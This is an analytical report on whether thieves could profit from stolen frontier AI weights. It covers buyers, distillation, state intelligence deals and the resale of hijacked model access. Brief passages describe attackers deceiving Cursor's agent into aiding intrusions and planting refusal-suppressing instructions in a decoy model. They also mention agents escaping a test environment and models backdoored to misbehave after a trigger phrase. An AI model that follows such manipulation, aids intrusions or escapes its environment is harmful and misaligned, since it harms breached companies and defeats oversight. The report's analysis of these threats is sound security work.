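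A seller can avoid this problem by letting the buyer question the model without handing over any files. But a seller who didn't have the weights could fake this test by passing the questions to the developer's public service and relaying the answers. To rule this out, the buyer would need to ask for something the public service doesn't offer, such as the model's answer after the seller has switched off a particular layer. An unreleased model that clearly outperformed everything on the market would be easier to prove genuine, because a fake seller would have no public service to pass the questions to.

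The seller could then deliver the file in pieces and hold back the last few until the money arrived. The FBI agent's split payment to Dimson worked on the same principle. But a competitor would be paying for an advantage over the rest of the market, and it still couldn't be sure of getting the only copy.

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how doubts about quality can destroy a market. In his example, used-car buyers can't tell good cars from "lemons" (bad ones), so they offer a price that reflects the average. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who stop selling, and the average quality and price fall further. Suppose a stolen model is worth $20 million to a competitor, but only one offer in ten is genuine. The competitor should pay no more than $2 million. Thieves who have a real model and expect more than that will stay away, so an even smaller share of the remaining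 offers will be genuine. Scammers selling fake copies of GTA V's code had this effect on a small scale, and the $25,000 that TeamPCP asked for Mistral's files may partly reflect the same doubts.

Sellers can't be sure of buyers either, since a company that shows interest may already have reported the offer, as happened in the Coca-Cola case. If each company a group approaches has a 50% chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them does is 12.5% after three approaches and about 3% after five. Getting a good price usually takes several bidders, and each extra bidder makes an arrest more likely.

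### Companies that did use stolen secrets

Some companies have used stolen secrets for years. Hytera and the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel are two that American courts have punished.

| | Hytera | Sinovel |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the secrets | Motorola, American maker of radios | AMSC, American supplier of turbine software |
| Source | Three Motorola engineers whom Hytera hired | AMSC's head of automation engineering in Austria, whom Sinovel recruited |
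| What they took | Thousands of files, including source code | Source code, copied from a computer in Wisconsin in March 2011 |
| Use | Radios that worked just like Motorola's | Software for its turbines, including several in Massachusetts |
| Harm the judge found | $214 million in lost profits | Over $550 million in losses |
| Criminal penalty | $50 million fine in March 2026 | $1.5 million fine, the maximum |

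The Hytera penalties come from the U.S. Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026), and the Sinovel ones from its *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services, and stole the software to avoid paying. Besides the fine, it agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million and other victims $850,000. The total was about $60 million, or 7.5% of the value of the contracts, although the $800 million would have bought hardware as well as software. AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce. Sinovel might have gone unpunished if it had used the stolen code only in China, but it also put the code into turbines in Massachusetts, and the American companies that built them helped the investigators, according to the department's *Chinese Company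 Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

Hytera paid far more, but much later. It began recruiting Motorola's staff in 2006, Motorola sued in 2017, and the criminal fine came in 2026. An AI model is out of date within about a year, so a company that used stolen weights could earn most of what it would ever earn from them before the first hearing. A distant fine would deter its managers less than the maximum penalties suggest.

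So American law doesn't stop every company from using stolen secrets. But Hytera and Sinovel each got the secrets through someone they had chosen, who had worked for the owner. Each company knew who it was dealing with and had someone who could explain the files. It could also reward the insider with a job, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. A company buying weights from an extortion group would have none of these advantages.

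A rival could also recruit insiders at AI companies. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Companies also hire each other's researchers openly, and much of what those researchers know comes with them legally. A competitor willing to steal would probably start with recruitment and have little need to buy from a gang.

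### Distillation instead of theft

AI companies can also get some of a rival's abilities by training on its model's answers (distillation). In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters found this paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese companies have since developed software to automate distillation.

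On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek allegedly used four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4.

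The agencies described large numbers of false accounts, and resellers called transfer stations that hide where a request comes from. When a developer blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

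None of the six companies answered requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. The ministry is right that the practice is common. Elon Musk testified this year that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill each other's models.

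Distillation carries much less legal risk than buying stolen weights. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that it isn't model theft, because the distiller never enters the developer's systems and sees only answers that any customer could get. That makes a trade-secret claim weak. Breaking a developer's terms of service isn't usually a crime either, though using false identities to get back in after a ban might break American computer-crime law. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also treats how the distiller got access as the main legal question.

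Collecting a model's answers is also cheap. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Assuming each exchange used 3,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $720,000. Even at ten times that, a company would have little reason to pay a gang millions of dollars for stolen files and risk prosecution.

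### What distillation leaves out

Reuters found that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. *D-Skill* (2026) tests an unusually simple version, in which an AI model compares a strong and a weak model's attempts at the same tasks and writes instructions for the weak one. The instructions closed 75 to 95% of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. They helped with planning, checking and using tools, but couldn't give the weaker model abilities it lacked, such as deeper calculation. The tasks were narrow, though, and training on millions of answers can transfer more than written instructions can.

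Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. The American agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly provide a starting point, and that the large gains come later, when a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check and learns from its own attempts. Zyphra also distils other models, which may bias the argument, but DeepSeek did train an early reasoning model this way without any distilled examples.

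There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but limited evidence about how much it helps them. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted, against 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. Those counts cover only Anthropic's models and only the accounts it caught. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the effect of the reported campaigns as very mixed.

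Stolen weights would give a competitor advantages that distillation doesn't. The competitor would have a model that had already been through the expensive practice stage, and could train it further. It could also use the model as a teacher without limit, seeing its hidden reasoning and the exact probability it gives to every possible next word. Distillers normally see neither, though the agencies say some have used trick prompts to extract the reasoning.

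Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that only better algorithms and data offer a chance of overtaking the leader. Stolen weights would also, at best, let a company match the leader, which would keep improving its models.

The extra value of stolen weights is probably small for a model already on sale, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within a point of Fable 5 on one demanding test without anyone stealing weights. It would be much larger for a model the developer keeps to itself, because outsiders can't distil answers they never see. Defences against distillation also raise the value of stolen weights. The three agencies suggested that developers quietly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers, and a company that can't trust a rival's answers has more reason to want the model itself.

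### Buyers beyond the reach of American courts

American trade-secret law can apply to companies abroad if part of the offence took place in the United States. In Motorola's case against Hytera, the appeals court counted Hytera's marketing of its radios at American trade shows as part of the offence, which let Motorola recover trade-secret damages for sales around the world, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality*. Motorola couldn't recover copyright damages for foreign sales because it couldn't prove that Hytera had copied the code from a server in Illinois rather than from an identical copy abroad. A developer with copies of its weights in data centres around the world could have the same difficulty.

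Courts can make a foreign company pay only if it has something to lose. Hytera's payments to Motorola under the civil judgment covered the whole $214 million. But according to Motorola Solutions' *Legal Actions Against Hytera*, an American court found in September 2025 that Hytera was still using the stolen secrets. Six of the seven employees prosecutors charged in 2021 are still wanted. Hytera says its business is recovering as it expands in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, according to Shao's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case*.

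The six companies in the September advisory would find it harder to use stolen weights openly. Several of them publish their own models' weights, so an American developer could download the files and compare them with its own. Their models also attract customers and cloud companies outside China, who would avoid a product built on stolen weights. The six companies could still privately train their own models on a stolen model's outputs, which would be very hard to prove.

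The US government could accidentally weaken this deterrent by punishing distillation as severely as theft, as some of its rhetoric implies it would. A company already under sanctions for distilling would then risk little more by buying stolen weights.

A small company with few assets and no foreign customers would have the least to lose, but it would also have the least money and the fewest chips. The only known claim that a Chinese company wanted stolen models comes from FulcrumSec, which described a laboratory in Suzhou seeking them for drug research at a price of a few million dollars. A government-backed laboratory would have different reasons for buying, as well as its government's protection.

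A gang could avoid many of these problems by selling the stolen model's answers as training data. The criminal offence requires the buyer to know that the secret was stolen, and a company that buys a file of solved maths problems from a broker may not ask where they came from. But running a model the size of Kimi K3 on two rented servers costs about $28 per million tokens, which is more than most customers pay a developer directly. So this would make sense only if buyers couldn't get access to the model any other way.

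A group that already has a complete copy of a frontier model has perhaps a 5 to 10% chance of selling it to a company for more than a million dollars. At a price of $5 million, the sale term (S) in the ledger would be worth $250,000 to $500,000, well below the $2.5 million expected from a ransom demand. Both figures are guesses, but a sale would become the better option only if the corporate buyer were much more reckless or the model were much further ahead of its competitors.

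## Would a state buy or take weights from criminals?

Governments risk much less than companies do by owning stolen weights. No court can make a foreign intelligence service stop using a model, and the service has no customers or share price to lose. Intelligence services have dealt with criminal hackers for well over a decade. Some give the hackers orders, some search what the hackers have already collected, some receive offers of stolen data from strangers, and some buy through commercial brokers. The hackers have rarely earned much from this, and a state that wanted a gang's copy of a frontier model could often get it without paying.

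### Hackers who work to order

The 2014 theft from Yahoo is the closest parallel to a theft of weights, because a state got a technology company's trade secrets through a criminal. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* summarises the indictment, which alleges that two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, directed the hacker Alexsey Belan instead of acting on an international notice that asked Russia to detain him. Belan had fled to Russia to escape extradition to the United States.

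Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database, which covered more than 500 million accounts. He also took the source code Yahoo used to make login cookies, the small files that keep users signed in to a website. With both, the group could forge cookies and open accounts without a password. It opened at least 6,500 accounts, including those of Russian journalists and of US and Russian officials.

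The indictment doesn't state how much the FSB paid Belan. The officers gave him information about the FSB's own investigations, which would have helped him avoid arrest abroad. He also made money by searching users' email for credit card and gift card numbers, collecting contacts from 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and redirecting some of Yahoo's search traffic for commissions. The officers asked Karim Baratov, a hacker in Canada, to break into more than 80 accounts at other email providers for a commission. He was sentenced to five years in prison in 2018. According to press reports of the sentencing, he usually charged about $100 per account, so the whole list would have earned him roughly $8,000.

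The Russian gang Evil Corp, which stole more than $100 million using malware called Dridex, had a similar relationship with the FSB. When the US Treasury sanctioned the gang in December 2019, it said that the leader, Maksim Yakubets, had been working for the FSB as of 2017 and that his tasks included obtaining confidential documents by hacking. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had ordered Evil Corp to carry out cyberattacks and espionage against NATO members, and that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former FSB official, had protected the gang after the sanctions. Neither government mentioned Russia paying the gang for this work.

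The FSB seems to have rewarded both Belan and Evil Corp mainly by leaving them alone. An officer who learned that a protected gang had a frontier model would probably ask for a copy in exchange for continued protection.

Contractors who work for a state can also handle very large amounts of data. *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to US prosecutors, Iran's Mabna Institute stole 31.5 terabytes (TB) of academic material, more than five times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits. A 2018 indictment alleged that the institute worked partly for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But the institute collected the material over several years from hundreds of universities, which is much easier than copying 5 TB out of one closely watched network.

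### A share of what criminals collect

Evgeniy Bogachev ran GameOver Zeus, a network of between 500,000 and a million infected computers that his gang used to empty bank accounts. The US Treasury sanctioned him in December 2016 over thefts of more than $100 million, and the FBI has offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest.

The Dutch security company Fox-IT, which investigated the network, found that someone had also used it to look for state secrets. The searches covered infected computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine, among other countries, and the terms included secrecy markings and the names of intelligence officers, which bank thieves would not need. Fox-IT speculated that this work had earned Bogachev some protection in Russia. The Treasury's sanctions covered only the financial crimes, so the evidence of state involvement is the searches, though it is hard to think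 of another explanation for them.

Intelligence services don't always need the criminals' cooperation. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that an FSB hacking unit had used a criminal botnet called Amadey to put its own spying software on devices linked to the Ukrainian military. Microsoft couldn't tell whether the unit had rented the botnet or broken into it.

A state could easily steal the weights from the gang that took them. The gang would have to store a terabyte or more, probably on rented servers, without a security team like the developer's. Once it announced the theft, any capable intelligence service would know which group to hack.

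### Offers to a foreign service

Cameron Wagenius, a US Army soldier with a secret clearance, belonged to the group behind the 2024 Snowflake thefts. After AT&T had paid the group, he demanded another $500,000 from it. For more than two weeks in November 2024, he emailed an address he believed belonged to a foreign country's military intelligence service, trying to sell it stolen information, according to a court filing quoted by Krebs on Security (2025). Days after the exchange apparently ended, he searched online for "can hacking be treason".

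An Army soldier linked to the Snowflake attacks allegedly tried to sell data to an address he believed belonged to a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors didn't name the country, but CyberScoop's *Army soldier linked to Snowflake attack spree allegedly tried to sell data* reports that he had looked into defecting to it, and that his searches were about Russia. Investigators didn't confirm that the address belonged to an intelligence service, according to the Miami Herald, and there is no sign that anyone paid him.

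A judge sentenced Wagenius, a U.S. soldier, to 70 months in prison in September 2026. Prosecutors put his total income from selling stolen data at about $1,500, according to Krebs (2026), *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*. He and two partners took more than $2.5 million in extortion payments, according to Kapko (2026), *Army soldier sentenced for spree of attacks*. That is over 1,600 times his income from sales, although his partners may also have sold data.

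The soldier wanted status among criminal hackers as well as money, according to a prosecutor quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). One of his alleged partners, John Binns, visited the Russian embassy in Turkey to ask about citizenship, according to Krebs on Security's sources. Young English-speaking extortionists who have something a hostile state wants may care more about refuge than about the price.

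Someone who offers secrets to a foreign intelligence service by email may be writing to the police. Jareh Dalke, who had worked for about a month at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, sent document excerpts to an undercover FBI agent he took for a Russian agent. The Dayton Daily News reports that he received $16,499 in cryptocurrency for the excerpts and asked $85,000 for the rest. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to nearly 22 years in prison. After any known theft of weights, the FBI would probably have agents posing as foreign buyers within days.

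### Brokers and contractors

Peter Williams was an executive, and later general manager, at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploits, which are programs or techniques for breaking in through software flaws that the maker hasn't yet fixed. Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government and others, paid him for them.

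Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that Williams copied Trenchant's sensitive code to a portable hard drive because the company kept it on a network with no internet connection. He removed anything that identified him or the company and sent the code over an encrypted channel. He signed a separate contract for each tool under the name John Taylor. The first was worth about $240,000, and one from December 2023 was worth $2 million. Operation Zero generally paid an initial sum after confirming that the code worked and agreed to pay more if it kept working. In one contract, Williams also promised at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month.

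The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, but Williams received $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He earned more than $2.25 million from his job over the same period, Zero Day reports. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and he must pay $11.3 million in restitution. He admitted costing his employer $35 million, so the broker paid less than 4% of that loss for the tools.

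Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one other user, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that customers outside NATO have used Operation Zero's exploits in ransomware attacks. The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* reports that the US Treasury also sanctioned an alleged member of the Trickbot crime gang who had worked with Operation Zero. Brokers like this already know both government buyers and criminals, so an extortion group with weights to sell could approach one of them.

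A broker also helps both sides claim ignorance. Williams's lawyer argued that Operation Zero also had commercial customers and that prosecutors had no evidence Williams knew a government would end up with the tools.

China has a larger market of this kind. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They said the company had billed the country's security ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. i-Soon did some of this work on request, but it also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a government office to buy it. An extortion group trying to sell stolen weights to a state would be doing something similar, except that i-Soon was an established supplier with regular customers.

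States also buy small things from ordinary criminals. Microsoft said in 2025 that Void Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia, probably bought stolen passwords on online criminal markets. The US has since charged a suspected Russian hacker with alleged links to the group, according to iTnews' *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign*.

### The auction of the NSA's tools

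In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers announced that it was auctioning hacking tools stolen from the NSA. It published some of them for free as proof, and technology companies soon confirmed that the tools exploited real flaws. The rest were in an encrypted file whose password would go to the highest bidder. The group also promised to release more tools to the public if bids reached 1 million bitcoin, then worth over half a billion dollars.

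By early October the group had received fewer than two bitcoin, or about $1,000. It then tried crowdfunding, and in December it offered to sell the tools individually or as a set for 1,000 bitcoin (nearly $800,000). No buyer came forward publicly. In April 2017 it published the password and a further set of Windows tools for free. Hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used one of those tools in the WannaCry attack a month later, and Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya in June.

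The price fell much as it had for stolen game code, but the Shadow Brokers' auction is weak evidence that no state would have paid. The terms were unreasonable, since losing bidders would not get their money back and the auction had no closing date. Bitcoin payments are also public. Many researchers suspected that the Shadow Brokers were Russian intelligence and never meant to sell anything. The auction does show that genuine tools of great value to governments can fail to sell in public, and that a state that doesn't buy them may get them later for free.

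| Seller | Goods | Price sought | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron Wagenius | Stolen phone records and other data | $500,000 ransom from AT&T; price asked of the foreign service unknown | About $1,500 from all his data sales |
| Jareh Dalke | NSA documents | $85,000 | $16,499, from an FBI agent |
| Peter Williams | Eight exploits | Up to $4 million in contracts | $1.3 million |
| i-Soon | Email inboxes | $10,000 to $75,000 each | Tens of millions of dollars in revenue from all its work |
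| Shadow Brokers | NSA hacking tools | Over half a billion dollars, then nearly $800,000 | About $1,000 by October 2016 |

Williams and i-Soon, the two sellers who made substantial money, dealt privately with regular buyers and delivered goods the buyers could check. Both sold things that already had a price. In September 2023 Operation Zero publicly raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million and said the tools were for a "non-NATO country", as Zero Day notes. No broker seems to have published a price for model weights.

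### Why a state might want a gang's copy

A state may be unable to break into a frontier developer on its own. RAND rates the leading state-backed groups as the most likely to succeed, and most countries have no comparable group. Governments that buy exploits from brokers because they can't write their own might buy weights for the same reason. Running a model is cheap by their standards. Running one the size of Kimi K3 for a year on the smallest set-up would cost roughly $760,000, well under half of what Operation Zero agreed to pay for one exploit.

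A stolen model would be most useful to an intelligence service for work that developers try to prevent. With its own copy of a model like Claude Mythos, the service could search for software flaws in private. The gain depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of the best open-weight one. A model already on sale may be only a few months ahead, but that head start in finding flaws would still be worth a lot to the service.

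Getting the weights from criminals would also help a state hide that it had them. The developer and the FBI would correctly blame the gang for the theft and might never learn that a state also had a copy.

States can also take the weights by force from a gang on their own territory. In January 2022 Russia's FSB raided 25 addresses linked to the ransomware gang REvil, detained 14 people, and seized 426 million roubles (about $5.5 million). It said it had acted at the request of the United States. A security service that can do this whenever it suits the government doesn't need to buy a gang's files. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a hacker there could not legally refuse to hand over the weights.

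### Why it might stay away

The most capable states would probably rather steal the weights themselves. Their hackers can stay hidden and come back for the next model, while a gang that demands a ransom alerts the developer, which then closes the security hole. A gang would also have only one version of the model, which becomes more outdated every month. China has another alternative to buying stolen weights, because its companies can train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

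A buyer would also have reason to distrust the files, since a gang might unknowingly sell one of Anthropic's decoys. A broker could test the model before paying, as Operation Zero did with exploits, and a full day of testing on the smallest set-up would cost only about $2,100. A test would expose a fake or incomplete copy, but it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to give subtly bad answers after a particular phrase. A state could reduce that risk by keeping the model away from its important systems.

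The threat of retaliation deters states less than it might seem to. The Russian exploit broker Operation Zero was the first target of a 2023 American law against major theft of trade secrets. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the law requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly benefit from such theft when it threatens national security. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, expects the US to use it more widely. But the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) lists only the broker, its owner and a company he set up in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around earlier sanctions. It imposes no sanctions on the Russian government. After the Yahoo breach, the US charged two FSB officers, but neither has stood trial in America.

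The US government would probably react more strongly to the loss of a frontier model than to the loss of eight exploits. China would risk the most, because its AI companies still want American chips, and tighter export controls could hurt them more than one stolen model would help. Russia, Iran and North Korea would risk less because they are already under heavy sanctions.

### Which route is likeliest, and who gets paid

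If a state gets frontier weights through an extortion group, it would most likely take a copy from a gang it already protects. The FSB's dealings with Belan and Evil Corp fit this pattern, and most organised ransomware crews are Russian-speaking. The gang would get little or no money for the copy, but it might get continued protection, which lowers the risk of arrest (A in the ledger). It could still demand a ransom or look for other buyers, unless the intelligence service told it to keep quiet.

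The loose English-speaking groups have no such protector. Many of their members live in the United States, Britain or Canada, where police would return any weights they recovered to the developer. To sell to a state, they would have to approach a foreign service, as Wagenius did, or find a broker. They would also risk longer sentences, since American law allows up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, compared with 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft.

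A state willing to pay would do better to buy from an insider. Williams had lawful access to a network that outsiders couldn't reach, understood what he was selling, and could support it afterwards. He also oversaw his company's investigation into the leak. An engineer at an AI developer could offer a state the weights, the code that runs them and advance notice of the next model, while an extortion group could usually offer only the weights.

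A group that already has a complete copy has perhaps a 10% chance of selling it to a state or a broker for a large sum. At $2 million, the price in Williams's best contract, the expected value of that chance would be $200,000. If the group collected only a third of the agreed price, as Williams did, the expected value would be about $65,000, less than a fifth of the median ransom among Coveware's recent cases. An unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills could sell for several times more. Some state is much more likely to end up with a copy, with a probability that is probably above 50% within a year, because intelligence services can also hack the gang or wait for it to publish the files.

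## Would criminals gain from frontier weights when open models and stolen accounts exist?

A group that can't collect a ransom or find a buyer could keep the stolen weights and run the model for its own use. Most criminals would gain little. They already use frontier models through stolen or resold accounts, sometimes at a few per cent of the official price, and they can download open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. Stolen weights would be much more useful to the few groups that look for unknown software flaws, because closed models are clearly better at turning flaws into working attacks, and developers restrict access to the models that do it best.

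### What criminals do with AI now

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that every attacker now uses AI. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese account of the interview, adds that Anthropic's latest quarterly misuse report found people in more than twenty countries trying to use Claude for malicious work.

Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University published a more systematic count in December. They reviewed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). Attackers used AI to scout targets, write malicious code, work through stolen data and carry out extortion. Models acted alone or nearly alone in only five cases. Those five included legal searches for flaws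 and trials in which agents escaped from a test environment, so criminals ran fewer than five.

Counts like this probably miss a lot of open-weight use. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies on AI companies' own analyses for evidence that attackers use AI tools. Those companies can see misuse of their own products, but not what criminals do with downloaded models.

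Some criminals get help from commercial AI tools by lying to them. The Russian-speaking crew behind the Aurora ransomware used the AI agent in Cursor, a tool for programmers, against seven companies. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) describes 28 sessions in April and May in which the crew persuaded the agent that the work was authorised security testing. The crew had already broken into the companies' networks, so the case shows that a commercial agent can help with the later stages of an attack, but not that it could have found a way in.

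Other criminals use models that belong to strangers. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's program sent it a full set of instructions. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the model was told to scan for new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. To prevent refusals, the operators told the model that reading password files was ordinary development work and that it was a devoted companion who would betray its user by refusing. The decoy had no real model behind it, so nobody knows how well the plan would have worked.

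### The market in stolen access

Symantec's case is an example of LLMjacking, the use of someone else's AI account, key or servers without permission and at their expense. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the practice to May 2024 and describes an industrialised trade by February 2026. Morin's employer, Sysdig, sells protection against LLMjacking, but Google's researchers describe the same growth.

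IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), another Chinese report of the Hultquist interview, describes dark-web sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost $200 a month, so the steepest discount would bring one down to $6. AI companies close accounts they suspect of abuse, so some sellers guarantee access and replace banned logins for free. Hultquist also described criminal and state-backed groups that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there.

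The victims pay for all this. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) puts some victims' losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"; Antipov, 2026) reports the most extreme case, in which criminals sold unlimited access for $60 while a victim received a bill for nearly $1 million.

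A stolen account gives a thief the use of the developer's chips as well as the model, but a thief who steals the weights has to find chips to run them. Half a million requests in eight hours is 62,500 an hour, while the two rented servers in Lambda's test of Kimi K3 could finish only about 520 long answers an hour. Many of the hijacked requests were probably short, but the gap is still very large.

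A second group resells access it obtained more or less openly. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their developers don't offer in China. Such resellers advertise on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, take payment through WeChat or Alipay, and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. The identity company Okta found other sellers using free sign-up bonuses and start-up credits, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. Many of the customers are probably ordinary programmers, but an extortion group could buy access too.

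The evidence on the Chinese trade is uneven. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk, cautions that the investigation rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Okta considers it highly probable, based on its interpretation of sign-up data, that people in China are getting around the restrictions.

Resold access to AI models is unreliable and exposes an extortion group's plans to other criminals. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* reports that resellers charge up to 90% less than the official price, but silently swap the requested model for a cheaper one in nearly half of calls. They also log every prompt and answer, and use the logs for fraud or sell them to companies that train models on them.

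Stolen weights would still struggle to compete on price. At an official price of $15 per million tokens, a 90% discount brings the price down to $1.50. If half the calls go to a worse model, the buyer effectively pays about $3 per million tokens from the good one. Running a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 on two rented servers costs about $28 per million tokens, or nine times as much.

Unlike stolen weights, a hijacked account can also give extortionists data to hold for ransom. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, about a campaign that resold stolen access on a site called silver.inc, points out that intruders can read the account owner's private conversations and company secrets.

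### Ordinary models sold as hacking tools

Instead of using stolen accounts, criminals can buy services that claim to have no restrictions. The Positive Technologies study found such services on sale for $60 to $700. Leaked source code showed that one of them ran an open Mistral model with hidden instructions to act as an AI without limits. Its advertised tools for scanning ports and generating viruses that change their own code did not exist, and it mostly restated public articles about security.

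The model was probably Mistral-7B, which CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) lists as one of its subjects. Mistral-7B came out in 2023, is free to download and runs on a home computer.

Of the more than 4,000 people who had registered, about 200 had paid. If each paid once, at a price within the range the researchers found, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000, enough to run a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 for between six days and about two months. One leaked service is a small sample, and many who registered may not have paid because the product was bad. But beginners seem to lack both the money to support a stolen frontier model and the knowledge to tell one from a fake. A seller who had frontier weights would be making the same promises as the fraudsters, to buyers the fraudsters had already cheated.

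### How far open models trail closed ones

An open-weight model gives a criminal most of what stolen weights would, so the gain from a theft depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared. The gap grows until a better open model narrows it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

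Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI's index shows an average of four months since January. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, finds a much longer gap on private tests than on public ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to public tests, which would make the shorter estimates too low.

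For extortion groups, hacking skill matters more than general ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models' lag behind the frontier in hacking skill has shrunk since 2025, when it was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, measured Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

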